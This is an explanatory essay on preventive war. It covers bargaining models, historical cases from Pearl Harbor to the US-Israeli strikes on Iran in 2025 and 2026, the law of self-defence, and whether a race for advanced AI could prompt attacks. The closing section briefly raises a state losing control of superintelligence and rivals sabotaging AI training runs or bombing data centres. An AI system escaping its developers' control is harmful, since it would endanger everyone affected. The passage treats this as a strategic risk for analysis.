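In the model, the challenger's share depends on its chance of winning a war, because the hegemon has to offer only enough to stop it from fighting. If that chance is one in five, output next year under peace is 64 lower than what a victor who kept everything could produce. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth about 58 today. Suppose that in a war the two sides together would lose 20 this year and 20 next year, or 38 in today's terms. The loss from peace is then larger than the loss from war, so no deal can satisfy both sides. If the challenger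 has an even chance of winning, the loss from peace is only 25, worth 22.5 today, and the two sides can avoid war.

A weaker challenger can be more likely to fight, even though it is less likely to win. Monteiro and Debs think even a rising challenger may attack because it is still too weak to demand fair terms, and they apply the theory to both Germany and Japan in the Second World War. They expect the danger to be greater when the challenger has only a small sphere of influence to draw on, and smaller when institutions such as the World Trade Organization make it harder for a powerful state to single out one country.

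Like Copeland, Monteiro and Debs trace the war to economic restrictions. They add that a deal to lift the restrictions might fail because the stronger country could impose them again. The United States had just shown that it could cut off Japan's oil. But its aim was to get Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China, not to keep a peaceful trading partner poor, and Japan could probably have had oil again if it had agreed. Japanese leaders refused because they saw withdrawal as another form of decline. They sincerely feared decline, but much of what they feared was losing the territory they had conquered.

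The attack on Pearl Harbor also differs from a preventive war in which the attacker captures nothing useful, because Japan needed the oil of the East Indies to keep fighting. Its leaders had no plan to conquer the United States and hoped it would tire of the war and negotiate. The attack instead united Americans behind the war, and by 1945 Japan had lost its empire and its fleet.

### Bismarck and the cards of Providence

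The times leaders refused to fight a preventive war matter as much as the wars themselves for judging how strong the motive is. France recovered quickly after Prussia and its German allies defeated it in 1870–71, and in 1875 it passed a law to enlarge its army. The elder Moltke, uncle of the general of 1914, thought Germany would do better to fight soon. A Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight. Britain and Russia warned Germany not to attack. Bismarck insisted that he had no plan to do so, and he may only have meant to frighten the French. In 1887 he again resisted generals who wanted war, this time with Russia.

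Bismarck brought on wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, but he objected to preventive war because he did not trust forecasts. He wrote that nobody could see the cards of Providence well enough to know that a later war was certain. He also had little to gain from another war with France. Germany had already taken what he wanted, and in 1875 the other powers had shown that they would not stand by as they had in 1870.

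Britain and France had a better reason to attack in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, but they did not. Levy argues that the critical factor in Britain's policy of appeasement was its leaders' expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary, because Britain was rearming too. Silverstone emphasises their fear that an attack would not solve the German problem and would leave an unstable peace that people regarded as illegitimate. They also worried about losing support for the war at home. The British had good grounds for doubting that one short campaign would keep Germany weak, though many people think with hindsight that Britain and France should have fought. Germany had already recovered from France's occupation of the Ruhr, its main industrial region, in 1923.

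### The American decision not to attack the Soviet Union

The United States had the strongest opportunity for preventive war in modern history. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and for several years afterwards it could do far more damage than it would suffer. Some Americans wanted to attack while this advantage lasted. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly urged Americans to become "aggressors for peace". A few days later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he boasted to a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week.

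President Truman rejected preventive war on moral grounds. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* recounts that he called such wars "weapons of dictators". NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, also said that a preventive war would be repugnant to many Americans. The moral objection was probably sincere, since it appears in private documents as well as in speeches.

But NSC-68 also gave a military reason against preventive war. It estimated that a nuclear attack alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and its European allies would have lost territory in the war. Truman therefore never had to choose between his principles and a reliable way to end the threat with few losses.

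By 1954 the American arsenal was much larger, and hydrogen bombs had made both sides' weapons far more destructive. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union could do it unbearable damage. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this violated every principle the country was founded on. President Eisenhower, who had raised the possibility a year earlier, asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory. He said they would be responsible for a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without a government or communications. At the end of the year he approved a policy that ruled out preventive war and any act intended to provoke war.

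Moral objections, allies and doubts about success all discouraged an American attack on the Soviet Union, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Levy notes that American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time, and the Carnegie Council article contrasts Truman's refusal with the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union and could not retaliate against American cities. This suggests that moral objections are more likely to prevent an attack when it would also be dangerous.

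### China in 1963 and 1964

The American debate about China is a better test, because China had no nuclear weapons yet and only a few important nuclear sites. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb could be disastrous. In July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would help limit China's nuclear programme, perhaps even by accepting American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials considered air strikes, sabotage and a raid by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan.

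Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because the United States would still be overwhelmingly stronger and China would have strong reason to be cautious. An attack might miss some of the sites, and China could rebuild the rest within a few years. The United States would suffer serious political harm in exchange for a delay, and the attack could lead to a larger war in Asia.

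On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open a strike if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. The advisers decided against an unprovoked attack less out of moral principle than because they had doubts about the strike and a lower estimate of the danger.

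China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so the Americans had misunderstood an important part of the programme they had considered bombing. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and by the end of the decade the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

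## Have preventive strikes since 1981 been lawful, and have they worked?

In 1964 American officials decided that bombing China's nuclear sites would delay its weapons programme too briefly to be worth the risk. Israel judged differently in the case of Iraq, and on 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad. Since then Israel and the United States have attacked several countries to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons. These attacks come closer to a war for safety alone than Rome's war on Carthage or Japan's on the United States, because the attacker has no use for a destroyed reactor. They also took place under international law that forbids preventive war.

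### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait until it is attacked. The United States and many other governments hold that the right is older than the Charter and also covers an attack that is about to happen.

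The usual test of imminence comes from an 1837 raid in which British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show an instant and overwhelming need for self-defence, "leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". A pre-emptive attack can pass this test, but a preventive war can't, because a government that fears what its rival will be able to do in five years has plenty of time to deliberate.

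Marc Weller, an international lawyer, sets an even stricter test in Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026). He thinks a state may strike first only if its enemy has prepared its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. It is not enough that both sides expect a war and that striking first would help. His example of a lawful first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, though that case is disputed.

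Nuclear weapons make this rule harder to defend. An army gathering at a border gives days or weeks of warning, but a missile gives minutes, and a rival that already has nuclear weapons may be too dangerous to attack. Some lawyers therefore argue that a threat is imminent when the victim has its last chance to stop it, even if the attack is a long way off. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls this the "last feasible window of opportunity". But the experts had in mind an attacker that was clearly committed to attacking. Without that condition, the standard would allow almost any preventive war, because a declining state believes its window is closing.

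A panel that advised the UN secretary-general in 2004 accepted self-defence against imminent attacks and wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council. It reasoned that letting one state act alone on such a threat would mean letting every state do so. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action, so a state that fears a friend of Russia, China or the United States may get no help.

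### The Begin and Bush doctrines

After the 1981 raid, the Israeli government said that "under no circumstances would we allow the enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" for use against Israel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said the raid would be a precedent for every future Israeli government. This policy, now called the Begin doctrine, depends on who is developing the weapon and does not require an attack to be imminent. It also protects a regional nuclear monopoly, because Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, though it has never confirmed this.

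President George W. Bush set out a broader policy in the *National Security Strategy* of September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States. The strategy accepted that the law required an imminent threat, but proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries". It argued that deterrence had worked against cautious Soviet leaders but might not work against terrorists, or against "rogue states" whose rulers were more willing to gamble. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The strategy called this pre-emption, although the policy would also cover preventive attacks. It also warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but did not explain who would judge whether they had.

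Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) contains the best-known moral argument against preventive war. Walzer lets a state strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it, is preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He rejects wars to preserve the balance of power because the balance is always changing, so fear of a shift would justify endless wars against people who have not yet done anything wrong. In 2002 he conceded that weapons of mass destruction had narrowed the gap between prevention and pre-emption. He treated Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq as a possible exception, since the threat was not imminent but Israel had no reasonable way to deal with it later. He still opposed the 2003 invasion because he thought inspectors could contain Iraq.

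In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban argues that wars would be far too common if every state had the right to attack growing rivals. India and Pakistan, for example, could each claim the right to attack the other, and knowing that the other could do the same would give both a reason to attack soon. Luban would allow a narrow exception against a rogue state that is militaristic, has a violent ideology and a record of violence, and is building up the means to do serious harm. The record matters because it makes a later attack likely, even if nobody can say when.

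Luban's exception is more attractive than the Bush doctrine because a rival's growth alone doesn't trigger it. The practical problem is that the attacker decides who counts as a rogue. Many governments sincerely see their main enemy as violent and ideological, and the enemy often sees them the same way.

### Iraq's reactor in 1981

France had sold Iraq a research reactor, usually known as Osirak, in the 1970s, and Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from building nuclear weapons, and French technicians and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have been watching the reactor. Begin did not trust either group to notice cheating or stop it. He also thought he had to act soon, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad,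 and an election three weeks later might bring a more cautious government to power.

Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor within a couple of minutes and returned safely, so Israel's military losses were about as low as they can be in a preventive attack. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter and asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. Israel ignored the request and suffered little lasting harm.

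For years people cited Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as proof that preventive strikes work. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. She found that before the raid some Iraqi officials and scientists were interested in nuclear weapons, but Iraq had no organised programme to build them, and the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose. After the raid Saddam Hussein started a secret programme with far more staff and money. He released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention to help run it.

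The new programme enriched uranium instead of making plutonium. This was slower and more difficult for Iraq, and mismanagement slowed it further, but it was much easier to hide than a large French-built reactor. By Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons by 1991, and the IAEA had missed most of the work.

Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam would probably have wanted a bomb sooner or later, and that the raid closed at least one way of getting it. The delay also mattered, because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before he had a weapon, and the war that followed let the United States bomb his nuclear sites and UN inspectors dismantle the rest. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that he would make this mistake. If he had invaded a few years later, people might now blame the raid for giving Iraq the bomb.

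### Syria's reactor in 2007

Israel attacked another reactor on 6 September 2007, at al-Kibar in the desert of eastern Syria. Syria had been building it secretly with North Korean help, and it resembled the reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Israel had first asked the United States to destroy the Syrian reactor. President Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies, though confident that the building was a reactor, had not found the other facilities Syria would need to make a weapon.

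The raid did Israel almost no harm. The Israeli government kept silent about it until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing important had happened and made it easier for him not to retaliate. Few governments protested. Syria levelled the site and let inspectors visit once, in 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

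Al-Kibar is the clearest success among the strikes since 1981, because Syria is not known to have tried again to build a reactor. Its differences from Osirak may explain the result. Syria depended on a foreign supplier for almost everything, so it could not easily replace what it had lost. It had also been caught breaking its promises, whereas Iraq's reactor had been under inspection. Luck mattered too, because civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and a few years later the Islamic State, a jihadist group, controlled the area around the site. If Israel had waited, that group might have captured a working reactor.

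### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

The American and British invasion of Iraq was a much larger operation, and the threat it was meant to remove did not exist. American leaders argued that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding his nuclear programme and might help terrorists. The invasion fitted the Bush doctrine, but the two governments mostly left the doctrine out of their formal legal case. They relied mainly on Security Council resolutions from 1990 and 1991, which they said allowed force again because Iraq had not disarmed. Most international lawyers thought only the council could decide this, and it had refused to authorise an invasion.

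Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical weapons. Saddam had deliberately left some doubt about this, partly because he wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous.

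The invasion removed Saddam within weeks, but the fighting went on for years. About 4,500 American soldiers died. The research group Iraq Body Count has recorded roughly 200,000 civilian deaths from violence since 2003. Researchers at Brown University put the cost to the American government at close to $2 trillion. Even a much smaller war would have been a waste, because there was no programme to stop. Inspectors already in the country could have established this at a tiny fraction of the cost.

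In spring 2003, North Korea said that Iraq's fate showed the danger of disarming and accepting inspections, and that only a powerful deterrent could prevent an attack. It had wanted a bomb long before then, so the invasion probably strengthened its resolve more than it changed its plans. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after secret talks that had begun before the invasion. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

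### Which programmes do states attack?

Attacks such as those on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iraq are easier to remember than attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, avoids this bias by counting both. Its data cover 1941 to 2000 and include American deliberations about attacking China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994.

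In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought a violent conflict before, if the other country was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. A shift in power is therefore not enough by itself to prompt an attack. Britain and France both built nuclear weapons after the United States did, and the United States did not consider bombing either.

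By this standard Iran had been a likely target since the 1980s, when it became the enemy of both Israel and the United States. But such slow-moving conditions can't explain why the attack came in 2025 instead of 2005 or 2015. Iran had recently become much weaker, which made attacking it less risky. In 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that was Iran's main means of retaliation, and had destroyed important parts of Iran's air defences. Iran's enemies also had more to fear from waiting, because Iran was closer than ever to having material for a bomb.

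### Iran in June 2025

Iran has always denied wanting nuclear weapons. By June 2025, however, it had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above what power stations use and close to the 90 per cent normal in weapons. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms on 13 June. By the agency's yardstick, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel's government argued that Iran was nearing the point where nobody could stop it.

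Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs on two underground enrichment plants. The fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran reported about 1,060 deaths, and its missiles killed around 30 people in Israel. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the nuclear programme, but the Pentagon estimated in July that they had delayed it by up to two years.

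Uranium in canisters is much easier to move than an enrichment plant, and Iran has never told the IAEA what happened to its stock. It also stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

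### The war that began on 28 February 2026

Eight months later Israel and the United States attacked again, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, where it hit data centres among other targets. It also blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

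Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a clear preventive reason for the war. He told reporters at the Capitol that within a year or a year and a half Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. The missiles concerned him partly because they would let Iran build nuclear weapons without fear of another raid. On this account, the United States fought because it would soon lose the chance to fight an easy preventive war.

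The timing fits Rubio's explanation. Iran had lost more than 70 air-defence systems and radars in the 2025 war, and in December former president Hassan Rouhani admitted that the country's skies had become "completely safe for the enemy". Iran was reportedly trying to buy replacements from China and Russia. But American leaders also spoke of changing the Iranian government, punishing it for killing protesters in January, and avenging grievances dating back to 1979. Rubio's argument shows that prevention was one motive, but not that it would have been enough without the others.

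Trump's own account of the first war also weakens the argument. He claimed that the June strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by several years, and if they had, Weller sees no overwhelming need to attack in February. Omani mediators had confirmed that Iran was offering important concessions on enrichment. Washington may have doubted that Iran would keep such a bargain once it was stronger. Iran also had reason to doubt Washington, since Trump had withdrawn in 2018 from an earlier nuclear agreement that Iran was observing.

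### Was Iran's threat imminent?

Rubio gave a second reason, which lawyers have called "double preemption". He said the United States knew that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would then immediately strike American forces, so the United States attacked first to reduce the damage. Trump contradicted him within hours.

Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* explains double preemption with three imaginary people. Isabella threatens to attack Ira, who warns that if she does, he will shoot Usa, who has nothing to do with their quarrel. Usa might have a right to stop Ira before he shoots, but if Isabella's attack is unjust, perhaps she should stop Isabella instead. Usa also has to predict correctly both that Isabella will attack and that Ira will then carry out his threat. If she is 80 per cent sure of each prediction, she can be only 64 per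 cent sure that Ira will shoot her.

The argument fails completely if Usa is helping Isabella, because Usa can then protect herself by withdrawing her help instead of attacking Ira. The United States had planned the attack with Israel for months, had supplied intelligence on Khamenei's whereabouts, and was Israel's main source of arms. It could have prevented the Iranian retaliation it feared by persuading Israel not to attack, or at least could have tried. This reply seems to defeat Rubio's second argument, but it does not address his first.

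Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, defends the war more fully in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. His main argument is that the United States and Iran were already in an armed conflict. Militias that Iran armed killed 603 American soldiers in Iraq, by a Pentagon count, and carried out more than 170 attacks on American forces in late 2023 and early 2024. Dunlap argues that, if so, the United States did not need to show that another Iranian attack was imminent.

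Several respected military lawyers agree with him. Weller replies that the law does not permit force in response to another state's generally hostile attitude, or as retaliation for past attacks. Another problem is that if an armed conflict had continued since 1979, or even since 2023, Iran could also lawfully have attacked American forces at any time without showing an imminent threat, which few of the argument's supporters would accept.

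Dunlap also argues that the threat was imminent in the looser, last-window sense. He cites a 2016 Obama administration report that lists the size of the expected harm and the chance of acting later among the relevant factors. Nuclear weapons could do great harm, and Rubio's line of immunity bears on the chance of acting later. But the list also includes the probability and immediacy of an attack. According to Weller, Iran was not preparing to attack American forces and was five to ten years away from a missile that could reach the United States. Dunlap replies that Iran could smuggle a bomb in on a ship, but Iran had no bomb. His argument explains why a government might want to fight, but offers much less evidence that Iran had decided to attack.

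He also suggests that the killing of thousands of Iranian protesters in January could have justified intervention, as some governments argued about Kosovo in 1999. He admits that no treaty gives states a right to intervene for this reason without Security Council approval. Weller adds that such an intervention could aim only to stop killings that were still going on.

Under current law, the critics have the better case. But states can change the law by what they tolerate, and they were more tolerant in 2026 than in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid. At its emergency meeting in February 2026, apart from Russia and China, only Colombia clearly framed its statement around the ban on force, according to Weller's Chatham House article. The council later condemned Iran's strikes on its Gulf neighbours. If this tolerance continues, governments will have less reason to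 expect a preventive war to lose them support abroad.

### Deaths and money

The United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal in June, after just over 15 weeks of war by the count in The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026), but fighting resumed in July. In early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the two countries were still exchanging strikes at a lower intensity, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and talks had stalled. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was "no trust."

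Estimates of the dead vary widely. In June Iran's judiciary put deaths in the 2026 war at 3,519, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı*. In November an Iranian official put the total for the 2025 and 2026 wars at nearly 7,200, including 623 children, according to Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has reasons both to publicise civilian deaths and to hide military ones. Subtracting the roughly 1,060 deaths of 2025 leaves about 6,100 for 2026, far more than the June figure, and the fighting since July has been too light to explain the gap.

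The November total is closer to that of Hengaw, a human rights group based in Norway, which counted about 7,650 dead and classed most of them as soldiers. A reasonable estimate for Iran is therefore 6,000 to 8,000. The war also revived fighting in Yemen and in Lebanon, where the health ministry has counted more than 4,000 dead. Estimates of deaths across the whole region range from about 9,000 to 15,000, including 73 people in Israel and at least 23 Americans.

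*Iran war costs US $48.3 billion* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's estimate of its own costs reached that figure in November, excluding billions of dollars in damage to American bases. The estimate had risen by more than a quarter between July and late October, according to *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (Stewart, 2026). Brown University researchers calculated in May that higher fuel prices had already cost American consumers another $40 billion, though some of that money went to American oil companies. Arab countries suffered larger losses, with a UN study in March expecting the war to reduce their output by $120 billion to $194 billion.

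The United States has captured nothing that could pay for this, so by the definition used here the war is a net economic loss. It could still have been worth fighting. If a nuclear-armed Iran would cost the United States $1 trillion over the coming decades, spending $48.3 billion would pay off if the war lowered the chance of that outcome by about five percentage points. This calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, and it holds only if the war made an Iranian bomb less likely.

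### What inspectors can see

Nobody outside Iran can check that assumption. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the 2026 war also hit nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency cannot verify how much is there. In its report of 13 November, the agency called this lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

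There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. Before June 2025 that would have been fairly reassuring, because inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants and would probably have noticed if uranium disappeared. It is much less reassuring now that they can't visit.

Iran could also have refused inspectors access even if it had no secret bomb to hide. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and an American reward for nuclear information, which Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* puts at up to $20 million. An inspector who confirmed that the uranium was in a particular tunnel would also be telling Israel and the United States where to strike. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in Iraq in the 1990s. Bombing makes it worse because the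 attackers then have more need of inspections, to learn what they missed, and the target has more to lose by allowing them.

### Delay and motive

A strike on a nuclear programme gains time, but it can also make the target want a weapon more. Which effect is larger depends on how far ahead the attacker looks. Suppose a country has a 30 per cent chance of trying to build a bomb and would need three years to do so. An attack would lengthen that to eight years but raise the chance that it tries to 70 per cent. The table gives the average number of years the attacker would spend facing a nuclear-armed rival.

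| Years the attacker looks ahead | Without an attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 8.4 |

The attack looks better than not attacking only to someone who plans less than about 12 years ahead. A government that expects to leave office soon has reason to favor a small raid like this, because its successors will deal with the consequences. If the attack did not change what the target wanted, it would be the better choice over any period. Syria may have been close to that case, but Iraq in 1981 was far from it.

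An attacker can strike again whenever the target rebuilds, but this becomes expensive if the target rebuilds quickly. In the earlier example of repeated strikes, attacking every year instead of every five years would raise the present cost from about 24 to 100, not much less than that of a full war. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again after eight months, and the second attack was far larger than the first. The target also learns from each round to bury its facilities deeper and reveal less about them.

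Delaying a nuclear programme is useful mainly because something else may end it in the meantime. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and Syria's civil war ended those countries' programmes, or at least their chances of reviving them, and neither event resulted from the Israeli raids. An agreement can also delay a programme. The 2015 nuclear deal removed most of Iran's enriched uranium and lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. It also kept inspectors in the plants, and it worked until the United States withdrew after three years.

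The strikes of 2025 and 2026 probably delayed any Iranian bomb by more than that, since they wrecked the known enrichment plants and killed many of the people who ran the programme. But the strikes have also given Iran stronger reasons to want a bomb. Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, was killed on the first day of the 2026 war. His successors can see that nobody has attacked North Korea since it tested its first bomb.

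## Could the race for advanced AI lead states to attack one another?

Iran's enrichment plants worried its enemies because they could help produce one kind of weapon. Advanced AI could increase a state's wealth and improve most of its weapons at once, so the shift in power could be much larger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a large number of capable AI agents to a skilled workforce that never gets tired. A country that could turn money into labour by buying chips would depend less on the size of its population, and its power could grow as fast as it could build data centres.

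The shift could also be unusually fast. Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. AGI could do AI research and design better systems, which could then design even better ones. If this process sped up, a lead of a few months could become enormous. At the extreme, a state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals and keep that power. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine AI that locates every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that could stop any retaliation.

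Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks a country that alone built superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had investigated the question replied to Delaney in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and put the chance below 10 per cent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to improve in many small steps, and more in some fields than in others, because scientists will still have to test discoveries and factories will still have to make things.

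### Fear of a shift that may never come

Fear of AGI could cause a war even if AGI would never have given anyone a decisive advantage, because leaders act on what they expect. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this argument in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A government might attack a rival it believed was about to find a way to destroy the government's nuclear weapons, even if no such way existed. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop a nuclear programme that had ended in 1991.

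Governments could easily make similar mistakes about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore judge the balance of power very differently and both enter a war expecting to win. One might already be at a severe disadvantage without knowing it if its rival had secretly broken into its computers. Delaney adds that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it.

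In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, but a government in a close race has good reasons to be secretive.

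### Who would attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI in three scenarios. In the bargaining model, the risk depends mainly on how large a power shift leaders expect, how soon they expect it, how long they think it will last, and whether an attack could prevent it without unacceptable harm to the attacker. A state that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to fight, and neither does one that could delay its rival by only a few months. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the study, stressed that the danger depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI.

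Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is surprising because most of the debate is about a state that has fallen behind and attacks the leader. But a state with a monopoly also faces decline, because it will lose its advantage when a rival catches up.

A state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than one that has fallen behind, because its attack is more likely to succeed and would bring it smaller losses. Suppose the state that is behind has an even chance of stopping the leader and would lose 20 out of 100 by attacking. The earlier rule adds the chance of failure to the relative loss, so this state should attack only if it thinks the chance of losing everything by waiting is above 70 per cent. A state that already has AGI might have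 a 90 per cent chance of stopping its rival and lose 10 by attacking, so it should attack if it thinks the chance of losing everything by waiting is above 20 per cent.

The state that is behind can also try to copy or steal the leader's technology instead of fighting, and a state with a monopoly may feel too safe to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949, which supports the estimate that the overall risk is low. But a state with a much larger advantage than the United States had then would have less reason to hesitate.

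### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states can threaten to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance, and so deter one another from seeking it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

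"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the state keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Those rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project early. They could begin by secretly interfering with training, the long computation that produces a model, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. On this argument, a state that expected such a response would not start the project.

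Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres.

Debs and Monteiro's theory of arming supports part of this argument, since a believable threat of attack can deter a weapons programme that rivals can see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that stability depends on each side being sufficiently able to monitor and sabotage the other. But AI is much harder to inspect than a nuclear programme. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

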